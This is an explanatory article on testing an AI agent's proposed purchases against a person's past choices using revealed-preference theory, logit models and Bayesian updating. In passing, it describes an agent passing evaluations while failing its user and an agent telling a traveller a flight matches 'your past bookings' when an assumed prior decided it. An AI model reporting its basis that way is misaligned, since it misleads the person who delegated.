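# Checking an AI Agent's Proposed Action Against a Person's Past Decisions

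## What does it mean to check an action against someone's past decisions?

An AI agent is a program that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a person, such as buying things, booking travel and sending replies. Many agents also have access to the person's past choices. Checking an action against past decisions means using those choices, before the agent acts, to estimate whether the person would choose the same action. The methods come from economics, statistics and machine learning. The oldest come from economics and date back to work on consumer demand in the 1930s.

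The example throughout is a traveller in Melbourne who asks an agent to book a flight to Washington, D.C. The agent can see the traveller's earlier bookings and, for some, the other flights on sale at the time. It has found an itinerary and is about to pay. The traveller is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. Buying this itinerary is the *proposed action*, a specific step the agent plans to take. The earlier bookings, each with its alternatives where the agent knows them, make up the *choice record*.

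### Why look at past choices at all?

An agent that does exactly what a traveller says can still buy a ticket the traveller wouldn't want. The Melbourne route comes from an example of this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), in which a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Washington. The agent finds one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never thought to rule out, and buys a nonrefundable ticket.

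A longer instruction helps up to a point. The traveller can add rules about layovers, overnight connections and baggage, but each rule covers only a case the traveller foresaw. Ellis and Huang expect instructions to remain incomplete. Designers of agent tests already include incomplete requests in their tests. In the travel task in *AcCoRD* (2026), the traveller has definite preferences, such as a favoured airline or category of hire car, but leaves them out of the opening request. The agent has to discover them in conversation, and only one option in the pool satisfies them all. Vague requests also leave the agent much discretion, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can pass its evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the task, often in ways that person will struggle to notice.

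Past bookings can fill some of these gaps. For example, a traveller who never mentions layovers may have turned down long ones five times. But a handful of choices is usually compatible with many different preferences, whereas an instruction can be as precise as its writer wants. In an experiment by Ellis and Huang on choices between lotteries, past choices were a slightly better guide than written prompts.

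### Four questions that are easy to merge

People say that an agent should do what its user "wants". In the flight example that could mean any of four things:

- Would the principal choose this itinerary?
- Would it be good for them?
- Have they permitted the agent to buy it?
- Did they ask for it?

A check against past decisions addresses the first. The answers to the other three can differ from it, and from one another.

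The traveller asked for the cheapest fare but would not choose the one with the dreadful layover. An agent can also do something the traveller would choose but did not ask for, such as adding a lounge pass for someone who has bought one on every long trip. A request also includes facts that records of past decisions don't, such as where the traveller is going this time. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) relays a case in which an AI concierge booked a nonrefundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Naples, Italy. A check that compared only price, star rating and breakfast with the guest's earlier stays could have approved that hotel.

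Even if the traveller would like the lounge pass, the agent still needs *authorisation* to spend the money. People seem to make this distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of 45 everyday and work scenarios, participants distinguished how much of a task an AI should carry out from where humans should keep authority. Some payment systems also require separate authorisation. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking that went ahead only after the customer had approved that flight and that amount.

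Welfare is harder to separate from choice, because economists have long used choices as evidence of it. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the extreme case of a person who has a clear idea of what would make them happy but, through a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always makes the choices that *minimise* their happiness. These choices are perfectly consistent, so a predictor that learned from them could get every one right, even though each leaves the person worse off. A more ordinary example is a traveller who always takes the 6 a.m. departure to save forty dollars and always regrets it.

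People also don't always choose with their own welfare in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that concern for others, views about justice and commitments to tradition all influence choice, and casts doubt on whether one notion of preference can be tied closely to both choice and welfare. An agent that passes the check will therefore book what the traveller would have booked, even when that choice is a mistake or a sacrifice. Correcting the traveller's mistakes is a separate task that risks paternalism, because someone else has to decide which of the traveller's preferences count.

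### Samuelson's idea, and the terms that grew from it

The idea of inferring people's preferences from their choices dates from 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson, then in his early twenties, published an article on consumer demand. Economists had traditionally explained purchases by *utility*, at first a quantity of pleasure, which nobody could measure. They had spent decades paring the notion down, but Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory still showed traces of it. He proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and building the theory on what an observer can see a consumer do. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a consumer who chooses *x* when *y* was also available reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his practical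 aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off. The theory also requires the choices to be consistent with one another, and economists later developed formal tests for this.

According to Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, Samuelson originally intended to move the theory away from subjective mental states altogether. Most economists kept his method without going that far, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Samuelson may have changed his own mind. Economists still tend to treat preferences as something in a person's head and choices as evidence of them. This dispute matters less for an agent about to buy a ticket, because the agent has to predict a choice, but it matters a great deal if someone then reads the prediction as a finding about what is good for the traveller.

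A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were available. A *stated preference* is one that the principal has put into words, such as "the cheapest flight". The other options matter because a receipt for a $1,700 ticket reveals very little by itself. If the traveller could also have bought a $1,300 ticket for the same trip with a far longer layover, they appear to have paid $400 more to avoid the wait. Rubinstein and Salant write a single observation as a pair (*A*, *a*), where *A* is the *menu*, the set of options open at that decision, and *a* is the option the person took. A complete choice record is a list of such pairs, but a folder of receipts contains only the *a* from each.

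This work still uses the idea of utility, but in a reduced form. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A simple one for flights starts at zero, subtracts the fare, and subtracts another $30 for each hour of layover. The resulting numbers rank the flights and reflect the rate at which the traveller would trade time for money, but they don't measure pleasure.

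People do not follow any such rule perfectly, so most predictors return a probability. The *approval probability* is a model's estimate of the chance that the principal would choose the proposed action. It depends on the other options available. For example, the principal may readily choose an itinerary when every alternative costs twice as much, but reject it when a better flight leaves an hour later.

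### Three verdicts

Suppose the agent proposes a $1,500 itinerary with a 19-hour layover, and the only other flight costs $1,850 and has a 2-hour layover. The proposal saves $350 but adds 17 hours of waiting. The conclusions a check can support depend on the traveller's past decisions. The table shows three invented records.

| Earlier choices | Compared with the Washington itinerary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
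| Accepted 19 extra hours to save $300 | Washington saves more for a shorter extra wait | The record supports the action |
| Refused 15 extra hours that would have saved $400 | Washington saves less for a longer extra wait | The record contradicts the action |
| Accepted 2 extra hours to save $120; refused 4 extra hours that would have saved $40 | Washington saves about $21 per extra hour, between the $60 accepted and the $10 refused | The record does not settle the matter |

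Here, an earlier choice can support or contradict the proposed action only if we assume that the traveller likes money and dislikes waiting, that the earlier trips are comparable with this one, and that the traveller has not changed since then. Under those assumptions, the earlier choice is enough to tell which it does.

In the last row, the two earlier bookings don't determine what the person would choose, even if we also assume that every hour of waiting is equally bad. Someone who values an hour at $15 and someone who values it at $30 would both have made the earlier choices. But with the Washington itinerary, the first would count the extra wait as a $255 loss and accept it to save $350, while the second would count it as a $510 loss and refuse. A night in an airport is also probably worse than the same number of hours spread over several afternoons, which makes the earlier trips an even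 weaker guide.

A record of past bookings can fail to settle a question either because the traveller has a firm view that the record doesn't show or because they have no view yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can close in exactly one way, for instance once the person reflects or learns more, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that cannot close at all. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) contrasts a recurring business trip, where an agent can readily book the cheapest nonstop flight, with a honeymoon, where people work out what they prefer as they choose. With a few more past bookings, an agent could probably work out what to book for the business trip, but even a hundred might not be enough for the honeymoon.

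### How "not settled" becomes "supported"

A system most easily misreports the unsettled verdict as support. To find a contradiction, it needs an earlier booking in which the traveller turned down a similar or better offer. But a search for conflicting bookings comes back empty whether the traveller has often accepted long layovers or has never encountered one.

Predictors that return probabilities have a similar problem. A common design scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so one flight nearly always ranks highest. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on communication between people and agents, includes a test prompt that also requires the model to choose a flight. The prompt lists earlier rounds of three flights each, with the user's pick, followed by a new round. It tells the model to infer the user's preferences, use its best judgement and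 not ask for more information. The answer must begin "The best option is Flight", so the model can only fill in the number.

That is a reasonable way to test prediction, and other prompts in the same paper have the model ask the user a question. But this answer format has no option for cases where the user's earlier picks don't settle the choice. The confidence measure doesn't identify those cases either. It comes from the model's numerical score for its answer, which may be high because of this user's history or only because of what the model has learned about travellers in general.

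The last record in the table shows how the substitution happens. The agent's model needs a figure for what an hour of waiting costs this traveller. Suppose it starts from a typical value of $12. The two earlier bookings are consistent with any value between $10 and $60, so they do nothing to correct it. At $12 an hour the extra wait costs $204, the saving is $350, and the model returns an approval probability of, say, 85 per cent. The agent then tells the traveller that the flight is a good match "based on your past bookings", but the starting value determined the result, and the traveller has no way of knowing that.

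Lowering the number would not fix this. An approval probability of 50 per cent can describe a traveller with a long record of taking such layovers about half the time, or a traveller about whom the model has no relevant data. Only the first traveller's record is evidence that they could go either way, and the agent cannot tell from the probability alone which traveller it is dealing with.

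## What do past choices logically imply about a new one?

We can see what a choice record can establish without help from a model's starting values by assuming only that the principal has one stable ranking of the options and always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. A record is *rationalisable* if some such ranking could have produced it. Economists know exactly which records meet this condition, and an agent can apply the same test to a choice the principal hasn't made yet.

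### Reversals and cycles

Suppose there are four itineraries from Melbourne to Washington, A, B, C and D, and each has the same fare and times whenever it is on sale. On one trip the traveller chose A when the only options were A and B, and on another they chose B when the only options were B and C.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* forbids direct reversals. If someone picks *x* from a menu that includes *y*, they must never pick *y* from a menu that includes *x*. So this traveller, who chose A over B, must not choose B when A is also available.

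Now suppose A and C are on sale. The traveller has never faced that pair, so neither choice would reverse an earlier one, and the weak axiom allows both. But anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Choosing C would complete a *cycle*, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Stronger axioms therefore forbid cycles of any length.

All this assumes that the traveller is never indifferent between two itineraries. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that someone who likes everything equally could have made any choices, so every record would pass.

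### The survivor test

An agent can turn the ban on cycles into a check on a proposed action:

1. Take one option from the new menu and add it to the record, as if the principal had chosen it.
2. Look for a cycle in the enlarged record.
3. If there is one, strike the option off. If there isn't, the option survives.
4. Remove the imaginary choice and repeat with the next option.

The record supports the proposed action if that action is the only option left, and contradicts it if it has been ruled out. If other options also remain, the record does not settle the matter. Here are the results for the traveller who took A over B and B over C.

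| New menu | Survivors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | Supports A, contradicts C |
| A, D | A, D | Settles nothing |
| C, D | C, D | Settles nothing |
| A, C, D | A, D | Contradicts C, does not decide between A and D |

The traveller has never accepted or refused D, so D could rank above A, between A and B, between B and C, or below C. A beats D in three of these four rankings, so there would be a 75 per cent chance that the traveller would take A if the rankings were equally likely, but nothing in the record supports that assumption.

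More bookings among A, B and C would not help. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the general result that, without further assumptions, the rankings that fit a record agree only on comparisons the record contains or implies through a chain, such as A over C. Further assumptions can settle more comparisons. For instance, if the traveller's preference between two flights never changes when both fares rise by $50, each past choice also settles comparisons at other fares. The conclusion then depends on that assumption as well as on the bookings.

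An agent that plans several bookings has to test them together, because a system that checks each one separately could approve a pair that no ranking could produce. For example, choosing D over A would fit this record, and so would choosing C over D. Making both choices would not, because C would then rank above D, D above A, A above B and B above C.

### The same test with prices

When the options have prices, a single purchase can rule out many alternatives. Suppose an agent orders groceries for someone who buys loose rice and lentils. A basket of (4, 1) means 4 kg of rice and 1 kg of lentils.

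- On the first trip rice cost $1 a kilo and lentils $2. The person bought (4, 1) for $6.
- On the second trip rice cost $2 and lentils $1. The person bought (1, 4), again for $6.

When the person buys a basket, they reveal that they like it at least as much as any other basket they could have bought for the same money. If the other basket was cheaper, they reveal that they like their own *more*. This is because people want more of at least something, so a basket that leaves money unspent can't have been their favourite. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) allows ties but forbids any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict one.

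The two trips satisfy GARP. The second basket would have cost 1 + 8 = $9 on the first trip, and the first basket would have cost 8 + 1 = $9 on the second. Both are over the $6 spent, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two baskets.

Now both foods cost $1 a kilo and the agent has $5 to spend. It can buy any basket (*a*, 5 − *a*), where *a* is the amount of rice. Both old baskets cost exactly $5 at the new prices, so choosing any new basket would reveal that the person likes it at least as much as either of them. This contradicts an earlier choice if the new basket would have cost less on that trip than the basket the person bought.

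At the first trip's prices, the new basket costs *a* + 2(5 − *a*) = 10 − *a* dollars, which is below $6 when *a* is above 4. At the second trip's prices, it costs 2*a* + (5 − *a*) = *a* + 5 dollars, which is below $6 when *a* is below 1. The test therefore rules out every basket with less than 1 kg or more than 4 kg of rice.

| Proposed basket | Cost on trip 1 | Cost on trip 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
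| (4.5, 0.5) | $5.50 | $9.50 | Contradicted by trip 1 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | $7.50 | $7.50 | Survives |
| (2, 3) | $8.00 | $7.00 | Survives |
| (0.5, 4.5) | $9.50 | $5.50 | Contradicted by trip 2 |

Every amount from 1 to 4 kg passes the test equally. An even split does no better than (2, 3) or (3.9, 1.1), even though it lies halfway between the two earlier baskets.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function under which no affordable basket ranks above the one the person bought. The function can also be continuous, increasing and *concave*, which roughly means that the person doesn't prefer extremes to mixtures. Adding those conditions therefore doesn't let the agent exclude anything more.

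Dziewulski and colleagues give the construction. For each trip *t*, with prices *p*ₜ and basket *x*ₜ, find a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive weight *λ*ₜ such that, for every pair of trips *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

The last product is the extra cost, at trip *t*'s prices, of the basket from trip *s*. Linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of linear inequalities, can find such numbers or show that none exist. The utility of any basket *x* is then the smallest of the values *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ).

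In the grocery example each basket would have cost $3 more than the person spent on the other trip. With both weights set to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utility levels differ by no more than 3. Let *d* be the second basket's utility minus the first's. For *r* kilos of rice and *l* kilos of lentils, utility is the smaller of

*r* + 2*l* − 6 and *d* + 2*r* + *l* − 6.

On the new budget these become 4 − *a* and *d* + *a* − 1. As the person buys more rice, the first falls and the second rises, so the best basket is where they meet, at *a* = (5 − *d*)/2. If *d* is 0, the person buys 2.5 kg of rice. If *d* is 2, they buy 1.5 kg. As *d* falls from 3 to −3, the prediction rises from 1 kg to 4 kg, the same range that passed the test. Each of these utility functions fits the two earlier trips perfectly, so an agent that fits one and reports the basket it ranks highest has picked a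 value of *d* that the person never revealed.

Shops sell many things only in whole units, so even someone with a perfectly stable ranking can violate GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the problem goes away if the person can also spend money on at least one divisible good, even one the observer doesn't see.

An agent also usually sees only part of what someone buys. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) explains that applying GARP to groceries alone assumes that the person's ranking of grocery baskets doesn't depend on what else they buy. Someone who buys fewer lentils in weeks when they eat out could break that assumption without being inconsistent.

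### Why passing is weak evidence

A pass is useful evidence only if a wrong action would probably have failed. In the grocery example, the range that past choices haven't ruled out covers 3 of the 5 kilos, so an agent that picked a basket at random would pass 60 per cent of the time.

The record's own consistency is even less impressive. The first two trips would conflict only if the person bought less than 2 kg of rice on the first and less than 2 kg of lentils on the second, out of a possible 6 kg each time. Someone who split the money at random would do both only one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and would look perfectly rational the rest of the time.

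Economists call a test's ability to catch such behaviour its *power*. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of comparing people with random choosers to Gary Becker in 1962 and says Stephen Bronars used it in 1987 to calculate how often these tests would detect random choices.

Power falls quickly as the number of goods grows. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) start with two budgets and two goods, where about 82 per cent (40/49) of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the share to about 95 per cent. They prove that for a fixed number of observations, and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added.

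This happens because every cycle includes at least one comparison in which a basket from one trip would have been affordable on another, even though goods were more expensive on average on that other trip. The basket must then be weighted heavily towards the goods that were not more expensive. Random spending across many goods is rarely so uneven, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely comes up nearly all heads.

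The effect is large even for an ordinary shopping list. Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers, using price variation from the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With ten shopping trips and nine goods, more than 90 per cent of random behaviour passed. Even with fifty trips, 95 per cent passed when there were twenty goods. An agent with a year of supermarket receipts could truthfully describe almost any proposed order as "consistent with everything you've bought".

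Experimenters can detect random choice much more reliably because they choose the budgets. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested a language model on budget problems where 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. An agent has only the budgets its principal happened to face.

It can instead assume more about preferences. One option is to divide the goods into groups and assume that the person's ranking within each group doesn't depend on the other groups. With 24 goods and ten observations, Crawford and Tian found that 99.96 per cent of random behaviour passed the test without this assumption, but at most 7 per cent passed when the goods were divided into six groups of four. The stricter test is much better at detecting random behaviour, but a failure may mean only that the grouping was wrong. For example, it is probably wrong to separate rice from lentils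 for someone who cooks them in the same pot.

### When the record contradicts itself

Real records often contain cycles, and a single cycle makes the survivor test reject every new option, because the cycle remains whichever option the agent adds. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, point out more generally that even a tiny violation prevents the exact theory from making coherent predictions about new choices.

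The usual remedy is to ignore small violations, and Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how much has to be ignored. Suppose someone spends $10 on basket X when Y would have cost $9.50, and later spends $10 on Y when X would have cost $9. The first purchase reveals a preference for X over Y and the second reveals the reverse, so together they form a cycle. To allow for small violations, a comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the person spent. If *e* is below 0.95, the first comparison no longer counts and the cycle disappears. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* that leave no forbidden cycle, which here is 0.95. This can be read as the person wasting up to 5 per cent of their budget.

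*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls this index by far the most widely used measure of its kind, but acknowledges criticism of it. One flaw matters for the survivor test. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the index can equal a perfect 1 even when GARP fails, if a comparison holds with exact equality. The comparisons in the grocery example hold with exact equality because both old baskets cost exactly the $5 available. If the agent tolerates even 1 per cent of waste, those comparisons stop counting and every basket on the new budget survives, including 5 kg of rice and no lentils.

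*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes two other indices of inconsistency. The *money pump index* is the amount a trader could extract by exploiting someone's cycles, and the *minimum cost index* is the lowest cost of removing enough comparisons to break them all. According to Andrews, money pump indices avoid the problem with exact equality but can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

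None of these indices determines how much inconsistency to allow in a new choice. Allen and Rehbeck propose allowing as much as the past choices contain. They find the smallest error that makes the past choices fit, then keep every new choice that fits with no more than that error. This restores usable predictions, though they concede that the assumption is questionable when the new situation differs a lot from the old ones. The check is also more permissive for a careless shopper than for a careful one, which seems right because a careless shopper's past choices imply less about a new one.

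### Bounds instead of a single answer

The range from 1 to 4 kg of rice is already a forecast. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test a record of choices, recover the preferences behind it and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. Such forecasts are usually ranges.

*Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) extends the idea to rankings that vary. The paper is mainly about a population of different people, but economists also use the model for one person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. The method lists every possible ranking and gives each a weight, and the weights must reproduce the percentages in the record. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest percentage that any such weights allow for a new choice.

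Suppose the traveller takes A over B on 80 per cent of occasions and B over C on 70 per cent. Then B ranks above A 20 per cent of the time, and C ranks above B 30 per cent of the time. Neither is true on at least half of all occasions, and on those occasions the traveller must rank A above C. The upper limit is 100 per cent, because some weights fit both figures with A always above C. So the approval probability for A over C is between 50 and 100 per cent, and getting a single number requires a statistical model with further assumptions. For A over D, the bounds are 0 and 100 per cent.

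More data of the same kind would not always narrow such ranges. Kitamura and Stoye show that the theory does not restrict how choices are distributed within a region where every option has the same relation to the earlier budgets. Baskets with more than 1 but less than 4 kg of rice form one such region, because the person could not have afforded any of them on either trip. Even thousands more purchases at the first two sets of prices would not show whether 2 kg is more likely than 3 kg.

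### Checking the agent's own ranking

The checks so far test one proposed action at a time. A more ambitious approach is to infer the agent's ranking from its recommendations and compare it with the principal's. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies when that is possible. Inferring the ranking is difficult because an agent may misread the menu, and nobody can observe its reading directly. For example, the concierge that booked a hotel in the wrong Naples may have ranked hotels exactly as its guest would have, but chosen from the wrong list.

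In their model, an agent interprets each menu and then recommends the highest-ranked option in its interpretation. What an observer can learn depends on how orderly those interpretations are.

| Condition on the agent's reading | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|
| *Monotonic*: if one menu contains another, so do their readings | Only part of the ranking, in general |
| *Doubly monotonic*: one reading contains another exactly when the real menus do | The whole ranking and every reading |
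| Doubly monotonic and *idempotent*: reading a menu a second time changes nothing | The same, and the agent reads every menu correctly |

If the reading is only monotonic, every recommendation can match what the person would choose even though the underlying rankings differ. Kops and Tsakas give an example with three options. The recommendations show that the agent ranks *x* above *y*, but *z* could be above both, between them or below them.

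Double monotonicity fixes that, but it still permits one kind of error, in which the agent consistently mistakes one option for another. Suppose the agent ranks A above B above C, exactly as the traveller does, but mistakes A for B, B for C and C for A. When offered A and B, it sees B and C and recommends B, although the traveller would take A. When offered B and C, it sees C and A and recommends A, which isn't one of the options.

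A tester can expose this by offering one option at a time. If an agent answers B when A is the only flight available, it is reading A as B. Idempotence rules out such mix-ups, and Kops and Tsakas state that an agent meets all the conditions exactly when its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom. But as they write the axiom, an agent that always recommended A would also satisfy it, even when A was not on the menu. The tester should therefore check that each recommendation is on the menu as well. The menu check is not enough by itself, because an agent could pass it by choosing at random from the menu.

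The model requires a recommendation for every possible menu, or 7 menus for three options and 1,023 for ten. Collecting that many is impractical with a person but feasible with software, and Andrews similarly notes that test problems for language models are easy to generate. The model also assumes that the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu, but many language-model agents don't. As Andrews stresses, an agent can be perfectly coherent and still pursue terrible goals, so a check must compare its ranking with the principal's.

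That comparison is limited by what is known about the principal. A tester could establish with certainty that one agent ranks D above A and another ranks A above D, and both agents would still agree with every choice the traveller has made.

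## How is a choice record turned into a probability of approval?

To get a single approval probability instead of a range, an agent has to assume two things that aren't in the choice record: how reliably the principal picks the option they like best, and how plausible each possible preference was before the agent saw any choices. The standard approach combines a formula for imperfect choice with Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence.

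### The logit model

The survivor test treats the principal as someone who always takes the highest-ranked option. The *logit model* assumes only that better options are more likely. If *u*(*a*) is the utility of option *a* and *A* is the menu, the chance that the principal chooses *a* is

P(*a* from *A*) = exp(*βu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every option *b* on the menu, including *a*. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The number *β* is the principal's *sensitivity* to differences in utility. If it is zero, they choose at random. As it grows, the chance that they take the best option approaches 100 per cent.

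One way to justify this formula is to assume that utility is partly hidden. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) write each option's utility as a part that depends on attributes such as fare and travel time, plus a random part that the observer can't see. The logit formula follows if the random parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

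Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. The version for two options is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), this model is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

Suppose the traveller is choosing between a direct flight and a connecting one. Let *v* be the extra amount in dollars that a direct flight is worth to them, and *p* the premium, the extra amount it costs. Then

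P(direct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*v* − *p*))).

With a sensitivity of 0.03 per dollar, the traveller takes the direct flight 50 per cent of the time when the premium equals the value they place on flying direct, 65 per cent of the time when it is $20 below that value, and 95 per cent of the time when it is $100 below.

Approval probabilities from menus of different sizes are hard to compare. If ten flights are equally good, the formula gives each of them 10 per cent, even if the traveller would be happy with any of them. An agent that buys only when the approval probability exceeds 80 per cent would book none of them.

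### Updating on three bookings

Suppose the traveller paid $40 extra for a direct flight once and $80 extra another time, but refused to pay $200 extra. The agent considers three possible values for a direct flight: $60, $120 and $240. It starts by giving each a probability of one third. These starting probabilities are the *prior*.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance that someone with that value would have made all three choices. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*.

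| Value of a direct flight | Takes it at $40 | Takes it at $80 | Refuses it at $200 | All three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| $120 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| $240 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The traveller paid $80 and refused to pay $200, so only the $120 value would be possible if they never made mistakes. The logit model keeps the other two values because it allows for occasional choices that go against the traveller's preferences.

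To get the approval probability at a new premium, the agent calculates the probability under each value and averages the results, weighting each by the posterior probability of that value. At $120, this gives 0.20 × 0.14 + 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.21 × 0.97, or about 0.53.

| New premium | Approval probability before the bookings | Approval probability after the bookings |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
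| $120 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| $600 | Near zero | Near zero |

The bookings made the agent much more confident that a direct flight is worth $120 to this traveller, but they hardly changed its predictions. They were about equally strong evidence against the low value and the high value, so their effects on the predictions nearly cancelled out.

The posterior also depends on the assumed sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.1 per dollar instead of 0.03, the same three bookings would give the $120 value a posterior of 0.89 instead of 0.59. An agent can also estimate sensitivity from the record, but three bookings provide very little information about it.

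The agent can also update after each booking, using the posterior from one as the prior for the next. The order of the bookings does not affect the result, because the calculation assumes that the traveller's preferences stayed the same.

### Where the $600 answer comes from

At a premium of $600, the model's approval probability is about five in a million. The traveller has never faced a premium above $200, so a figure this extreme can only come from the formula.

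Without the formula, economic theory supports a weaker conclusion. *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (Bhattacharya, 2020) studies populations in which each person decides whether to buy a single item. If everyone maximises utility, the share who buy cannot rise when the price rises and incomes stay the same. The same reasoning suggests that this traveller is no more likely to pay $600 than $200. But the record contains only one decision at $200, a refusal, which wouldn't be surprising even from someone who accepted that price a third of the time.

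A small change to the model shows that the record has little to do with the $600 figure. Suppose an employer pays for one trip in ten, chosen at random, and on those trips the traveller takes the direct flight whatever it costs. The agent can't tell which trips these are, and everything else stays the same.

| | Original model | With an employer who sometimes pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the three recorded choices | 0.37 | 0.35 |
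| Approval probability at $10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Approval probability at $120 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Approval probability at $600 | 0.000005 | 0.10 |

The two models fit the bookings almost equally well and give nearly the same probability of approval at $10 and $120. At $600 their probabilities differ by a factor of about 20,000. Neither probability is high enough to justify buying the ticket, but the first model implies that asking the traveller would be a waste of time, while the second implies that the traveller would say yes on one trip in ten.

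### How many choices are enough?

A longer record would help, but how much depends on what the agent assumes about the person's preferences. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) distinguish between finding a utility function that explains past purchases, which Afriat's theorem shows how to do, and finding one that also predicts new purchases. Prediction is harder, and if the assumptions about preferences are weak enough, no amount of data can guarantee success.

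*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2006 proof by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of purchases is enough to learn to predict the rest if an agent assumes only that utility is concave and never falls when the person gets more of something. Choices on some budgets may barely limit choices on others. There are arbitrarily large collections of budgets on which the person could buy noticeably more or noticeably less of some good each time, and every combination of these choices would fit some permitted utility function. If a shopper's budgets come from such a collection, and it is much larger than the record, the record doesn't settle most new purchases. This is a worst case, so an agent may still predict a particular shopper well, but it has no guarantee of doing so.

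Stronger assumptions make learning possible. The simplest is *linear* utility, where each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount to the person regardless of what else they have. Suppose a shop has one packet of coffee and one of tea, the coffee costs twice as much, and someone buys only the coffee. Under linear utility, the coffee must be worth at least twice as much to them as the tea.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm uses purchases like this to narrow the range of possible value ratios for every pair of goods. It can then work out what the person will buy at new prices, unless a price ratio that matters falls inside a range that is still open. The number of purchases an agent needs depends on the type of preference it assumes:

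| Assumption about preferences | Purchases needed |
|---|---|
| Utility is concave and never falls with more goods | No finite number is enough |
| Demand is smooth: a small change in prices or income changes the basket by at most a known multiple | Grows very steeply with the number of goods |
| Utility is linear | Proportional to the number of goods divided by the permitted error rate |
| The person uses goods in fixed proportions | Does not grow with the number of goods |

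The linear and fixed-proportion results are from Balcan and colleagues. Fixed proportions are easy to learn because a single basket can reveal them. If someone always eats two parts rice to one part lentils, one shopping trip shows the ratio.

For smooth demand, *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, which builds on Beigman and Vohra's work, gives a number of purchases that is always sufficient, though fewer may be enough. Halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 2ⁿ⁺³, where n is the number of goods, ignoring some slower-growing terms. The factor is 128 for four goods and more than 8 million for twenty.

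All these guarantees assume that new decisions come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm, for example, can leave some ranges of value ratios open as long as ordinary prices are unlikely to fall inside them. If the distribution of prices then changes, new prices may fall inside an open range every time.

The guarantees also hold only on average. If premiums above $500 come up once in a thousand trips, an agent could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95 per cent accuracy target. An agent may also create unfamiliar decisions itself, for example by searching far more websites than the traveller did and finding flights unlike any on the earlier menus.

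### Borrowing from other people

Nothing in the traveller's record justified giving $60, $120 and $240 equal starting probabilities. Other people's choices can provide a better starting point. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* uses many people's choices to estimate how much they value each attribute on average and how much they differ. These estimates form the prior for a new person. Arcanjo and colleagues point out that this works only if the new person's preferences come from the same population and the earlier decisions were comparable. A prior based on commuters' choices could be a poor fit for someone planning a honeymoon.

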